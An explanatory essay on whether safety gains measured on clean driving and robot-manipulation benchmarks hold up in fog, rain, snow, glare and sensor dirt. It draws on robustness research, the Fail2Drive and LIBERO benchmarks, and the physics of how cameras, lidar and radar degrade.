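# Why safety gains on clean tests may not hold in degraded conditions

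## The inference from clean tests to degraded conditions

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together do all of a vehicle's driving, within conditions the maker sets in advance. Its two main tasks are perception and planning. Perception uses readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to work out what is on the road and where. In planning, a part of the system called the planner uses this information to choose a path and a speed.

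For a long time, developers built these parts separately, along with modules for mapping and for predicting the movements of other traffic, and then connected them. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of newer designs, treats this modular pipeline as the conventional one. Each module has its own task, so engineers can usually tell which one failed, but the connections between modules are the weak point. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that a perception module's detection score can improve without helping the planner much, and that the planner may work from a summary that omits some of what the sensors recorded.

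An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one trained network that goes from sensor data to a planned path. Most such networks learn by imitating recorded driving. A vision-language-action model is an end-to-end model built around a language model that reads images, and it often outputs a written explanation of its plan. The design began in robot manipulation, as Yang, Li and colleagues note in *VLM-CASE* (2026), and moved quickly into driving. Guan and colleagues warn that an explanation may not match whatever produced the path, so an explanation that mentions slowing for fog doesn't prove that the car will slow.

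### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares the path a system plans with a recording of a real drive, so the system's choices never change what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the system drives, usually in a simulator, and must respond to the results of its choices.

Suppose a planner steers half a metre too close to the kerb. An open-loop test records a small error, and the next frame shows the car where the human driver had it. A closed-loop test continues from the planner's position, where the view of the road is rare in the training data because careful drivers seldom drive there, and the planner may make a second error that adds to the first. Guan and colleagues also point out that open-loop tests penalise a safe path if the human driver took a different one. Closed-loop tests avoid both problems but depend on the simulator, which may not reproduce rain realistically.

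### What counts as degraded

A clean condition is the daylight, dry, undamaged and familiar setting in which developers usually train and score a system. In a degraded condition, weather, light, dirt, sensor faults or the state of the road reduce what the system can sense or do.

Degradation can affect the air, the light, the sensors and the road, and a winter storm at dusk can degrade all four at once. Fog, rain and falling snow weaken and scatter the signals that sensors depend on, which shortens the range at which they can detect objects. A low sun or an unlit road can cause lighting problems. Mud, water drops or a fault can impair a sensor even in clear air. The road may be icy, flooded or broken, and its markings may be worn away or covered by snow.

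Trouble on the road surface differs from the rest in one respect, because it changes what the vehicle can physically do. Snow can cut the grip between tyre and asphalt by half or more, according to Yang and colleagues. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, give a simple formula for the effect on stopping distance in metres:

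distance = (s × r) / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

Here s is the speed in kilometres per hour, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction coefficient, a measure of grip. At 30 miles per hour with a one-second reaction, the formula gives 25.84 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 50.72 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). The wet figure assumes a very slippery road; with f = 0.5 it would be about 32 metres. Suppose a camera system first recognises a stop sign at 35 metres in any weather, so its detection score is the same on both roads. The car could stop about 9 metres before the sign on the dry road, but would overshoot it by about 16 metres on the slippery one.

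Regional variation is separate from degradation. Signs, traffic rules, road users and climate differ between places, so driving in an unfamiliar country on a clear noon can cause a large distribution shift (a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it meets in use) even when every sensor works perfectly. Deliberate attacks are also outside the subject because, unlike fog, they are designed to do the most harm. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the terms for approving fully automated vehicles, similarly lists fog, rain and sunlight as "operational disturbances" and deals with unauthorised access under another heading. Some experiments include both kinds of test. Vassilev and colleagues tested in fog and low sun, and also on stop signs whose colour and texture they had deliberately altered, but only the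 fog and low sun count as degradation here.

### The inference and its five premises

The inference is that if system B beats system A on a clean test, B is also the safer of the two in degraded conditions. Developers seldom state this, but anyone who picks the top scorer on a clean test for a service that will run through the winter is relying on it. So is a developer who cites a better clean score as evidence for a claimed fix, meaning a change that supposedly removes or reduces a known failure. Robotaxi recalls have put claimed fixes on public roads.

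There are good reasons to infer performance in degraded conditions from clean tests. Clean tests are quick and repeatable, especially open-loop ones. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report that a closed-loop evaluation in the CARLA simulator takes hours per model and gives results that vary from run to run, while an open-loop test is far faster and almost perfectly reproducible. Testing in real fog is harder still, because nobody can schedule fog or repeat the same conditions for a second car. A system that misses pedestrians at noon is also unlikely to find them at dusk in the rain. Wang and colleagues also cite work by the robotaxi company Waymo, which found that open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed a regular curve as models of one design gained data and computing power. The relationship did not hold between different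 designs.

The point about pedestrians at noon is a sound reason to reject bad systems, but it is little help in ranking good ones. The eight planners that Wang and colleagues compare all score between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions on NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark made from real recordings. Differences that small are weak evidence of how the planners would compare in fog.

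To get from the clean score to the conclusion, five things have to be true:

1. The clean score measures safe behaviour.
2. Gains survive the change of conditions. (Effective robustness, how far a model's score under shift exceeds what its clean score would predict, is one way to measure this.)
3. Degraded tests resemble the conditions that the vehicle will meet.
4. What holds in one region holds in another.
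5. Where performance does fall, the system notices and falls back safely.

Any of these can fail on its own. For example, a foggy river town might have to choose between two driverless minibuses, A and B, where B scores higher on clean tests.

The score may reward staying close to a recorded human path, and B may stay closer while braking later for pedestrians. In fog, B would then keep both its lead and its late braking. Alternatively, the score may count collisions accurately, and B may win because it detects small details far ahead. Fog would hide those details and make B slightly the worse driver of the two, though never bad enough that it should stop driving. A realistic fog test would have revealed this decline.

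Suppose B keeps its lead in a fog test where software lays an even grey veil over the images. River fog also leaves drops on the lens, and these erase the lead. In a second case, the test is fair for the river town, but a town across the border buys B because of the result. B finds its way through fog by white edge lines, which the second town does not paint. In a third case, B drives better than A in both towns, in any fog that either bus can handle. On the few mornings when the fog is too thick for both, A pulls over and B keeps going.

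The fifth premise can partly make up for the others. If B reliably stopped whenever it met conditions it couldn't handle, most mistakes about fog tests or foreign roads would cause delays rather than injuries. But this can't make up for a bad score, because if a bus has always braked late for pedestrians, there is no fall in performance for a monitor to detect.

### When the score is not about safety

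The premise about the score can fail even in clear conditions. Wang and colleagues compared seven planners' open-loop path error, the distance between the planned and the recorded path, with their driving scores in closed-loop simulation. The rank correlation was −0.36, which is not evidence of a relationship in such a small sample (p = 0.43). UniAD had the smallest path error of the seven but the second-lowest driving score, 37.72. Hydra-NeXt had a larger error and the highest driving score, 65.89. They also cite an earlier result that should concern anyone who relies on path error. A small network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration matched the best open-loop scores on a standard dataset. Because the network had no view of the road, fog could not have lowered its score by hiding anything.

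Newer open-loop scores track closed-loop driving better. NAVSIM's combined score covers collisions, departures from the drivable road, time to collision, comfort and progress. Across eight planners, its rank correlation with the closed-loop driving score was 0.90, while the correlation for the collision component alone was only 0.45. *iPad* (2025), which introduces a planner of that name, compared 20 training snapshots of each of two versions and found that those with better open-loop collision scores tended to drive worse in closed loop. According to the paper, this is likely because recorded traffic never reacts to the car.

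Even a closed-loop driving score measures more than safety. The score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies it by 0.50 and, under one of the two protocols in use, each spell of driving too slowly multiplies it by 0.70. Two slow spells therefore multiply it by 0.49, which lowers the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does. A planner that sensibly drove very slowly through fog could lose points for it. SafeDrive, a cautious planner, ranked third in open loop but fifth in closed loop, and Wang and colleagues blame such penalties for the drop. That explanation is less certain than they suggest, because the protocol behind those scores counts slow driving separately.

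### Keeping the vehicle out of the fog

A developer can argue that it doesn't matter whether safety gains hold in fog if the vehicle never drives in it. The maker designs a driving system for a particular set of places, weather, speeds and times, called its operational design domain, and that domain can exclude fog.

This is a serious reply, since a shuttle that runs a short loop in dry daylight avoids many hard questions, and regulators have built on it. The European Commission leaves the maker to set the domain, but requires the system to recognise the domain's limits, anticipate leaving them, and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre at the boundary, stopping the vehicle in a safe condition. The conditions it must recognise include rain, snow, fog, light level and lane markings. The list is open-ended but doesn't mention standing water. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first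 global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft, as summarised in the law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), required makers to describe the domain by geography, road type and condition, weather and lighting, but set no numerical performance thresholds.

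But the reply depends almost entirely on the fifth premise. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025) discuss an automated truck that runs between depots and whose domain excludes heavy snowfall. The truck has to classify the conditions correctly, recognise that they put it outside its domain, and then stop. They regard leaving the domain as inevitable, because no designer can fully specify an open road. Snow also degrades the sensors that have to detect it, and if the truck fails to detect the snow, nothing triggers the stop and it drives on in weather it wasn't designed for.

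Checking several models against each other is at best a partial safeguard. Vassilev and colleagues drove a test car at 25 miles per hour towards a stop sign partly hidden by a person. At 19 metres, the distance the car needed to stop, none of the five detection networks picked up the sign. The obstruction was a person rather than weather, but a monitor that looks for disagreement between models would also fail to flag a sign that they all missed in fog.

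The boundary also has to be in the right place. A limit on the weather, such as "no heavy rain", does not always match the limits a trained network gets from its data, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes. A possible remedy is a second network trained to spot unfamiliar input, though *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) leaves such detectors out of its method on the ground that each would need its own operational design domain.

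Stopping the vehicle can also carry more risk in degraded conditions. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving, defines the goal of the stop as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) avoids calling that condition safe, since the remaining risk may still be too high. A car stopped in fog on a motorway, for example, meets the definition but may still be in danger. Poor grip also lengthens the stop. The European regulation aims for braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared, but a road with a friction coefficient of 0.25 allows only about 2.5. A vehicle travelling at 30 miles per hour would then need about 37 metres to stop, compared with 22 at the target rate.

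The other option is to slow down. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes a move towards using the domain as a live input while the vehicle drives, so that a vehicle near its limits can continue with reduced functions. This avoids leaving a truck stationary on the motorway, but the truck is then driving in a degraded condition, and its developer again needs evidence that it can do so safely.

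## How far gains on clean tests carry over

A developer looking for that evidence will often have a new version of the software that beats the old one on clean tests. The second premise is that this improvement holds when conditions change. To check it, the developer needs to score both versions on clean tests and under shift, then compare the four scores. The usual methods of comparison can rank the same two versions in opposite orders.

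### Measuring the loss

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two image classifiers, programs that name the object in a photograph. Classifier A gets 80% of ordinary test images right and 75% of those in a shifted set. Classifier B gets 90% and 76% right.

| Measure | Calculation | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
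| Absolute drop | clean score − shifted score | 5 points | 14 points |
| Relative drop | absolute drop ÷ clean score | 6% | 16% |
| Share of gain retained, A to B | gain in shifted score ÷ gain in clean score | – | 10% |
| Effective robustness | shifted score − β(clean score) | +8 points | −6 points |

In the last row, β(x) is the shifted score to expect from an ordinary model whose clean score is x. Taori and colleagues estimate it by plotting many models that had no special robustness training, with clean scores on one axis and shifted scores on the other, and fitting a straight line. Before fitting, they convert each score p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), so the line is

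logit(β(x)) = a × logit(x) + b

The logit stretches the scale near its ends, so a step from 98% to 99% is about 18 times as large as a step from 50% to 51%. In the table, ordinary models with the same clean scores as A and B are assumed, for illustration, to score 67% and 82% under shift.

A has the smaller drop on both measures, although B is right slightly more often on the shifted images as well as on the clean ones. Drops tend to make weak systems look better than they are, because a system that already does badly on clean tests can't get much worse. The relative drop can also understate a loss of safety. If a car avoids a collision on 99% of clean runs and 98% of foggy ones, the relative drop is only about 1%, but the collision rate has doubled.

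The share of a gain retained is closer to what a buyer choosing between A and B wants to know. However, it is one difference divided by another, so a small error in either score can change it a great deal when the two systems have similar scores.

Effective robustness corrects for the clean score, but it depends on which models define the line. A model can also score well above the line and still be less accurate under shift than the model it replaced. Taori and colleagues found this with adversarial training, which teaches a network on images that software has altered to cause mistakes. On a test that takes the worst answer from a run of neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness. Yet the adversarially trained versions of one common network, ResNet-50, were on average 8.5 points less accurate under shift than the plain version. Taori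 and colleagues call this before-and-after comparison relative robustness, and they want a useful remedy to be positive on both measures. The before-and-after comparison is surely the first one to ask for when judging a claimed fix.

### Why progress might transfer

The evidence for the second premise comes mostly from image classification, where researchers can easily test hundreds of models. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models built for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs. All 78 standard models were less accurate on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that other researchers had collected using the original method. But the models that did better on the old set almost always did better on the new one, and a straight line accounted for practically all the variation (r² = 1.00 after rounding). Hardly any of the methods meant to increase robustness made a model more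 accurate on shifts of this kind than the line predicted. Training on far more data sometimes did, by one or two percentage points.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the result to more than 3,000 models and a wider range of shifts, including satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from new cameras. Changing the amount of data, the length of training or the design of the network moved models along the same line. One of the closest fits came from adding artificial fog to the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 test set, where clean accuracy accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy on the foggy images across 790 models.

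That result supports the second premise about as strongly as any result could, but the fog was simulated with an image filter. Taori and colleagues found only a weak correlation (r = 0.24) between models' effective robustness to image corruptions and their effective robustness on ImageNetV2. A model can therefore do well on artificial fog without handling naturally different images any better.

Miller and colleagues also offer a simple mathematical model in which such lines appear. Suppose there are two kinds of object, and the measurements of each kind form a round cloud of points in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α, multiplies their spread by γ, and tilts the line joining them in a random direction. For a linear classifier that has learnt nothing about that direction,

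Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α / γ) × Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit, a rescaling much like the logit. The approximation gets better as the number of dimensions grows.

The formula also shows a weakness in using the share of a gain retained, which can change even when effective robustness does not. With a slope of 0.7, raising the clean score from 60% to 70% raises the shifted score from 57.0% to 64.3%, which is 73% of the gain. Raising the clean score from 90% to 95% raises the shifted score from 81.5% to 87.5%, or 120% of the gain. All four models lie exactly on the line, so none has any effective robustness, and the shares differ only because the second pair started higher.

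For some shifts, accuracy on the shifted images did not follow a straight line with clean accuracy. With random Gaussian noise, which loosely resembles the grain in a photograph taken in poor light, clean accuracy accounted for only 44% of the variation. A possible reason, based on the mathematical model, is that this noise changes the shape of the clouds as well as their size. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same statistical shape as the images, the figure rose to 93%. The worst result came from networks that look for tumours in tissue slides. Networks with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% at a new hospital.

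### Where the line flattens or reverses

In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) retrained each of 19 networks on six practical tasks, such as recognising diseased cassava leaves. The networks' ImageNet accuracies ranged from 57% to 83%. Among those above 70%, each extra point on ImageNet was associated with a gain of 0.05 points or less on four of the six tasks. The gains were larger for wildlife photographs (0.11 points) and images of human proteins (0.29 points).

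Scores on these tasks could still improve. In grading eye scans for diabetic damage, extra data, larger images and more varied training raised ResNet-50's score to 0.896 on the task's scale of agreement with doctors. ResNet-152, a deeper network of the same family, reached 0.890 with such changes, while the best entry in the original competition reached 0.936. Fang and colleagues stress that their experiment differs from the one by Miller and colleagues because these networks could learn each new task before the test. A car driving in fog for the first time has had no such training. The experiment applies more directly to a developer who adopts a newer vision network for its benchmark score and then retrains it on winter recordings.

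A flat line means that effort spent on clean gains doesn't help under shift, but a line that slopes downward would be dangerous, because each clean gain would make the system worse under shift. This can happen when a model relies on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. The white edge lines that minibus B followed would be such a shortcut if relying on them more raised its score on the clean test.

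Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for reversals in the tumour slides. They trained thousands of classifiers with a method that pushes each one to rely on different features. Higher accuracy at the familiar hospitals went with higher accuracy at the new one up to a point, and with lower accuracy beyond it. The reversal disappeared when they kept only ordinary models trained for the same length of time and pooled them in one plot, and they think earlier studies missed it for this reason. They also found reversals, some clearer than others, in four of five further datasets. The study shows that reversals occur in real data, but not how often they occur in normal development, because much of the evidence comes from models that few developers would build.

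Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the relationship between clean accuracy and accuracy under shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which they had linked the type of object to its region, and added label noise with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that memorised every wrong label, those with higher clean accuracy did worse under shift. The relationship was positive when the labels were correct, and weaker but still positive when training on noisy labels stopped before the networks had memorised the errors.

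To memorise a wrong label, a network has to use irrelevant details of the image, and a shift can change those details. For a linear classifier, Sanyal and colleagues prove that under certain conditions a shift turns a right answer into a wrong one with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = k × (τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

Here k is the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses, τ and M are the smallest and largest weights it gives them, γ measures how directly the shift pushes against those weights, σ is the randomness of the shift, and C is the largest margin by which the classifier is right. The bound rises with k. In the simulations, more training data made the problem worse, because the same error rate gave the classifier more wrong labels to memorise. The satellite experiment used noise at a probability of 0.5, which is extreme, so it is better evidence for the mechanism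 than for the likely size of the effect in a driving dataset.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most leading benchmarks for distribution shift could not have revealed a reversal, in which models that do better on the original data do worse on the shifted data, because the shifts leave harmful shortcuts intact. They treat a straight-line relationship between the two accuracies as a sign of this defect. That seems a little too quick, since a line could also mean that the models had no harmful shortcut to begin with.

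Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) answer part of that objection in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* by examining subsets of the shifted test sets. They used photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. Across nearly 3,000 models, accuracy at the familiar sites correlated with accuracy at a new site at 0.89. They then searched the new site's photographs for a subset in which the relationship reversed, and found one of about 1,000 photographs, 16% of the total, where the correlation was −0.77. This subset contained partly hidden animals and infrared night shots. The photographs they left out tended to look like the training data, with a bobcat in the middle of the frame in daylight.

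Because a search for the worst subset will find a bad one, Salaudeen and colleagues checked the result on models that had played no part in the search. Random subsets of the same size kept their positive correlation. In one dataset of drawings and photographs, the correlation reversed in only a small subset. Still, the wildlife example is worryingly similar to driving. Each release could raise a fleet's average performance over a winter of mixed conditions but lower its performance at night when parked cars partly hide pedestrians.

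### Fail2Drive

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) examines this question for closed-loop driving in the CARLA simulator. The benchmark, released in April 2026, has 100 pairs of short routes, and the routes in each pair share a location and traffic. One route uses situations from standard CARLA, which the models encountered in training, and the other introduces a single change from one of 17 new scenario classes, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian.

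The study tested seven learned models, running each with three random seeds. The main score is the harmonic mean of the driving score and the success rate, which is closer to the lower of the two.

| Model | Clean score | Shifted score | Clean success rate | Shifted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 86.4 | 64.8 | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| SimLingo | 80.9 | 62.2 | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | 80.8 | 67.5 | 78.5% | 61.1% |
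| HiP-AD | 72.4 | 61.5 | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| Orion | 52.5 | 48.5 | 52.0% | 46.0% |
| UniAD | 41.2 | 33.9 | 36.3% | 27.6% |
| TCP | 30.3 | 27.5 | 39.1% | 31.4% |

The headline result is an average fall of 22.8% in the success rate. That is a relative drop, equal to about 15 percentage points.

Gerstenecker and colleagues don't calculate the share of a gain retained, but their table includes the scores needed to do so. SimLingo's clean score is 8.5 points above HiP-AD's, but its shifted score is only 0.7 points above, so it retains about 8% of its lead. TransFuser++ has a similar clean lead over HiP-AD, 8.4 points, and retains 6.0 points, or 71%. A buyer who saw only the clean scores would have no reason to prefer TransFuser++ to SimLingo.

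The 8% is a rough figure because it depends on the score used. SimLingo keeps 54% of its lead over HiP-AD on the driving score alone, but falls behind on the success rate, with 55.0% against 56.7%. TransFuser++ keeps a larger share than SimLingo on all of these scores, so the contrast between the two is more reliable than the exact percentage for either.

The table also gives some support to the second premise. Across all seven models, the clean and shifted rankings correlate at about 0.89. A line fitted to the seven pairs of main scores on a logit scale explains roughly 93% of the variation, with TransFuser++ about 3 points above it and PlanT 2.0 about 5 below. Seven models are far too few to estimate β properly, and the line is fitted to the same models it is used to assess. But most of the agreement comes from the gap between strong and weak models. Among the top four, the only ones anyone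 would consider using, the rank correlation is 0.4 on the main score and zero on the success rate, though four models are a tiny sample.

### What the models had learnt

The size of the loss depended heavily on what had changed. For the four strongest models, the main score fell by an average of 7.2% when they had to slow or stop for something that looked unfamiliar, and by 33.6% when they had to steer around it. In scenarios that called for unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a blocked road, it fell by 53.6%.

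Some of these failures look like shortcuts. PlanT 2.0 receives the true positions of objects from the simulator, so it cannot misperceive them. It scored 100 on a standard construction site, but 0 after Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign. TransFuser++, by contrast, fell from 33 to 0 when they removed the main warning sign. Neither had learnt to avoid whatever is blocking the lane. PlanT 2.0 also had the largest relative drop in main score of the seven, 25.0%, so the sensors should not be blamed for every loss.

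One scenario puts a wall across the road. Four of its five versions show a full-size picture of a road, and the fifth is plain brick, which is probably easier to recognise. The right response is to stop and wait 60 seconds until the wall disappears. Every model's score fell from about 100 to 0. SimLingo followed the road in the picture and identified a car in it. TransFuser++ also failed, although a printed picture does not hide a wall from its lidar.

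For the wall, the matching clean route is an empty road, so the paired comparison is between driving along a clear street and dealing with an obstruction that the models had never learnt to wait for. The collapse is real and dangerous, but the models hadn't shown on the clean test that they could handle such an obstruction, so it doesn't show that they lost a skill. The task was possible, since a rule-based driver with full information from the simulator scored 94.6 on the shifted routes.

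Fail2Drive also changes scenarios rather than weather. Its closest test to a degraded condition uses stop signs partly covered by textures, one of which imitates snow. Three of the four strongest models handled these signs well, but SimLingo's stopping offences rose from 6% to 33% of runs, mainly because it stopped too far before the line. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that a model's lead on clean tests can vanish when scenarios change, but it provides only weak evidence about fog. A later training method, ROSE-Drive, has already improved on the benchmark's original scores.

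### Robot arms

Robot manipulation offers a check with more models and more kinds of change. LIBERO is a set of simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a tin of soup in a basket. By 2025 many vision-language-action models completed more than 90% of them. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, took ten models and changed one thing at a time. Success rates for four of them, in percent, were:

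| Model | Clean | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | New lighting | Sensor noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 76.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 51.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 25.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 79.4 |

Sensor noise, which includes image blur and jitter, is the closest of these to a degraded condition. UniVLA scores one point higher than π0 on the clean test but 54 points lower under noise. Removing the wrist camera from OpenVLA-OFT lowers its score by less than 2 points on the clean test and by about 25 under noise, so someone choosing parts by their effect on the clean score might well have left the camera out.

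Fei and colleagues then investigated why such fragile models scored so well. When they blanked out the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm often reached for the original object. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) similarly attributes scores above 90% largely to rote memorisation of the training set. LIBERO's standard test scenes closely resemble its training scenes, so a model could score well by repeating movements it had learnt.

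Later models have recovered much of this loss. With a changed starting position, the success rate rose from 37.2% for OpenVLA-OFT to 66.0% in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) and 96.2% in *ΔWAM* (2026). The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reached 88.1% under sensor noise. On the clean test, however, ΔWAM scored 98.2%, only 1.1 points above OpenVLA-OFT. Progress, like weakness, can be hard to see in clean scores near the ceiling. ΔWAM still has trouble with new camera viewpoints and large rearrangements of the scene.

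*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (October 2026), a broader test, found the gap again. It applies 22 changes before a task begins and 20 while it is under way, and compares 17 robot models on tasks held back from its training data. OpenVLA-OFT and MolmoAct2 have nearly identical clean scores, 97.1% and 97.2%, but average 58.9% and 71.2% under the first group of changes. Across all 17 models, the correlation between the clean ranking and the ranking under those changes is about 0.77, calculated from the published scores. Among the six models with clean scores of 95% or more, it is 0.03. Clean rank therefore barely predicts rank under those changes among the top models, much as in Fail2Drive, which used different machines and tasks.

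The timing of a change also matters. One model, LingBot-VA, succeeded 56.7% of the time when the target location for an object changed before the task began, and 29.2% when the location changed partway through. Driving into a fog bank may also be harder for a car than setting out in fog, though none of these robot tests includes anything similar.

These figures also depend on how severe the testers made the change. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) repeats each change at three strengths. For the robot model GR00T-N1.7, success with a shifted camera fell steadily, from 63% to 46% to 29%. With an out-of-focus camera, it fell from 67% to 64% at the second strength and to 47% at the third, so a developer who tested only the first two would have reported that blur had little effect.

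## How weather, light and dirt degrade perception

Blur barely affected the robot model in LIBERO-MOR until it became severe. Severe blur may have removed detail that the robot needed, or the network may have failed to recognise detail that was still in the image. More training can teach a car's network to recognise detail in a poor image, but it can't restore what the sensor never recorded. If the information is lost, the car needs another sensor, a closer look or a lower speed.

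### Cameras

Fog droplets scatter light. They deflect some of the light travelling from a pedestrian to the camera, and they deflect daylight into the lens, which lays a grey veil over the picture. The usual model comes from Koschmieder's theory of visibility:

I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

Here I is the brightness the camera records, J the brightness of the object in clear air, A the brightness of the fog, and d the distance in metres. β measures how strongly the fog weakens light per metre, so t is the share of the object's light that gets through. The fog adds the same amount of light to two surfaces at the same distance, and the difference in brightness between them shrinks to t times its value in clear air.

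Visibility is the distance at which contrast falls to a small threshold, often 2%. For a visibility of 100 metres, solving exp(−100β) = 0.02 gives an extinction coefficient β of about 0.039 per metre. An object 60 metres away then keeps about 10% of its contrast, since exp(−0.039 × 60) ≈ 0.10.

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour) needs 60 metres to stop. It travels 20 metres during a one-second reaction and another 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres while braking at 5 metres per second squared. Even when visibility is 100 metres, the camera has to detect a pedestrian from 60 metres away, at a tenth of the normal contrast, or the car will be too close to stop.

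The contrast threshold that defines visibility also needs checking before anyone compares two fog tests. *A Multi-Modal Benchmark for Long-Range Depth Evaluation in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Walz, Ramazzina and colleagues) uses 5% instead of 2%. At that threshold, an object 60 metres away in fog with 100-metre visibility keeps about 17% of its contrast.

Whether 10% is enough depends on the camera. Suppose it records brightness in 256 levels, and a pedestrian's coat is 100 levels brighter than the hedge behind it. At 60 metres in the thicker fog, the difference is about 10 levels, which is faint but usable. At 120 metres it is less than one level, so the camera may record the same number for both, and no software can then use that image to tell them apart.

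Darkness makes camera images noisier because photons arrive at random. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons typically varies by about 100, or 1%, while one that collects only 100 varies by about 10, or 10%. Glare hides detail because each pixel has a maximum reading. Once a low sun has pushed a pixel to that maximum, a traffic light in front of the sun doesn't change the reading. A shorter exposure might have captured the traffic light, but processing the image afterwards can't recover it.

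Dirt stays on the lens after the weather clears. Mud blocks part of the view, and a water drop smears it by bending light. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also lists condensation, which scatters light at the lens or sensor window much as fog does in the air.

### Lidar

Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness hardly affects it, but its pulses cross the fog twice. *Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) simulates this by multiplying the strength of each echo by exp(−2αR), where R is the distance and α measures how strongly the fog weakens the laser, as β does for visible light. If the fog weakens both equally, an echo from 60 metres returns with about 0.9% of its clear-weather strength.

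The droplets also send back echoes. In the simulation, if the fog's echo is stronger than the car's, the lidar records a point in the empty air between it and the car, and none on the car itself.

A film of water on the road absorbs some of the pulse and reflects some of it away from the sensor, as a mirror would. If the remaining echo is weaker than the sensor's background noise, that patch of road disappears from the scan. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, 2026) reports that snowflakes produce false returns, hide objects and weaken the signal.

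### Radar

Radar degrades more slowly because its waves are longer. A 77-gigahertz car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, roughly 500 times the size of the droplets in Walz and colleagues' fog chamber, so fog hardly disturbs them. Raindrops are closer in size to the waves, which is why *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) ranks rain as the worst weather for radar.

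Even so, radar's signal loss in heavy rain is moderate. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) puts it at about 10 decibels per kilometre in rain of 25 millimetres an hour, compared with about 35 for a common type of lidar at similar visibility. The round trip to an object 60 metres away is 120 metres, over which the radar signal keeps about 76% of its strength and the lidar signal about 38%. In fog that cuts visibility to 100 metres, the lidar's loss would be nearer 170 decibels per kilometre.

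Radar measures distance and speed well, but it returns few points from each object, which makes shapes hard to distinguish. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) reports that a film of water on the radar's cover can bend the beam, whereas ice has no effect. Wet snow is therefore likely to be worse than dry snow. Eren Aksoy, who coordinates a European project on driving in bad weather, presents recordings from the road in *Are We Ready for Snow-tonomous Driving?* In them, wet, sticky snow visibly degraded the lidar and camera within 8.5 seconds, while the radar got worse more gradually.

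### Lost or misread

Trained networks often rely on fine texture, such as the edge of a kerb, and on context, such as the lane lines around a car. Fog, blur and snow remove both. In *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024) found that motion blur cut the DETR3D detector's score by 37%, even though it hardly changed the overall spread of brightness values in the images. This suggests that the detector relied on fine detail, though blur also destroys some information outright.

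Training data makes the problem worse because labelled recordings of harsh weather are scarce, as Aksoy points out. A network trained on few examples of snow-covered cars has little chance to learn what they look like.

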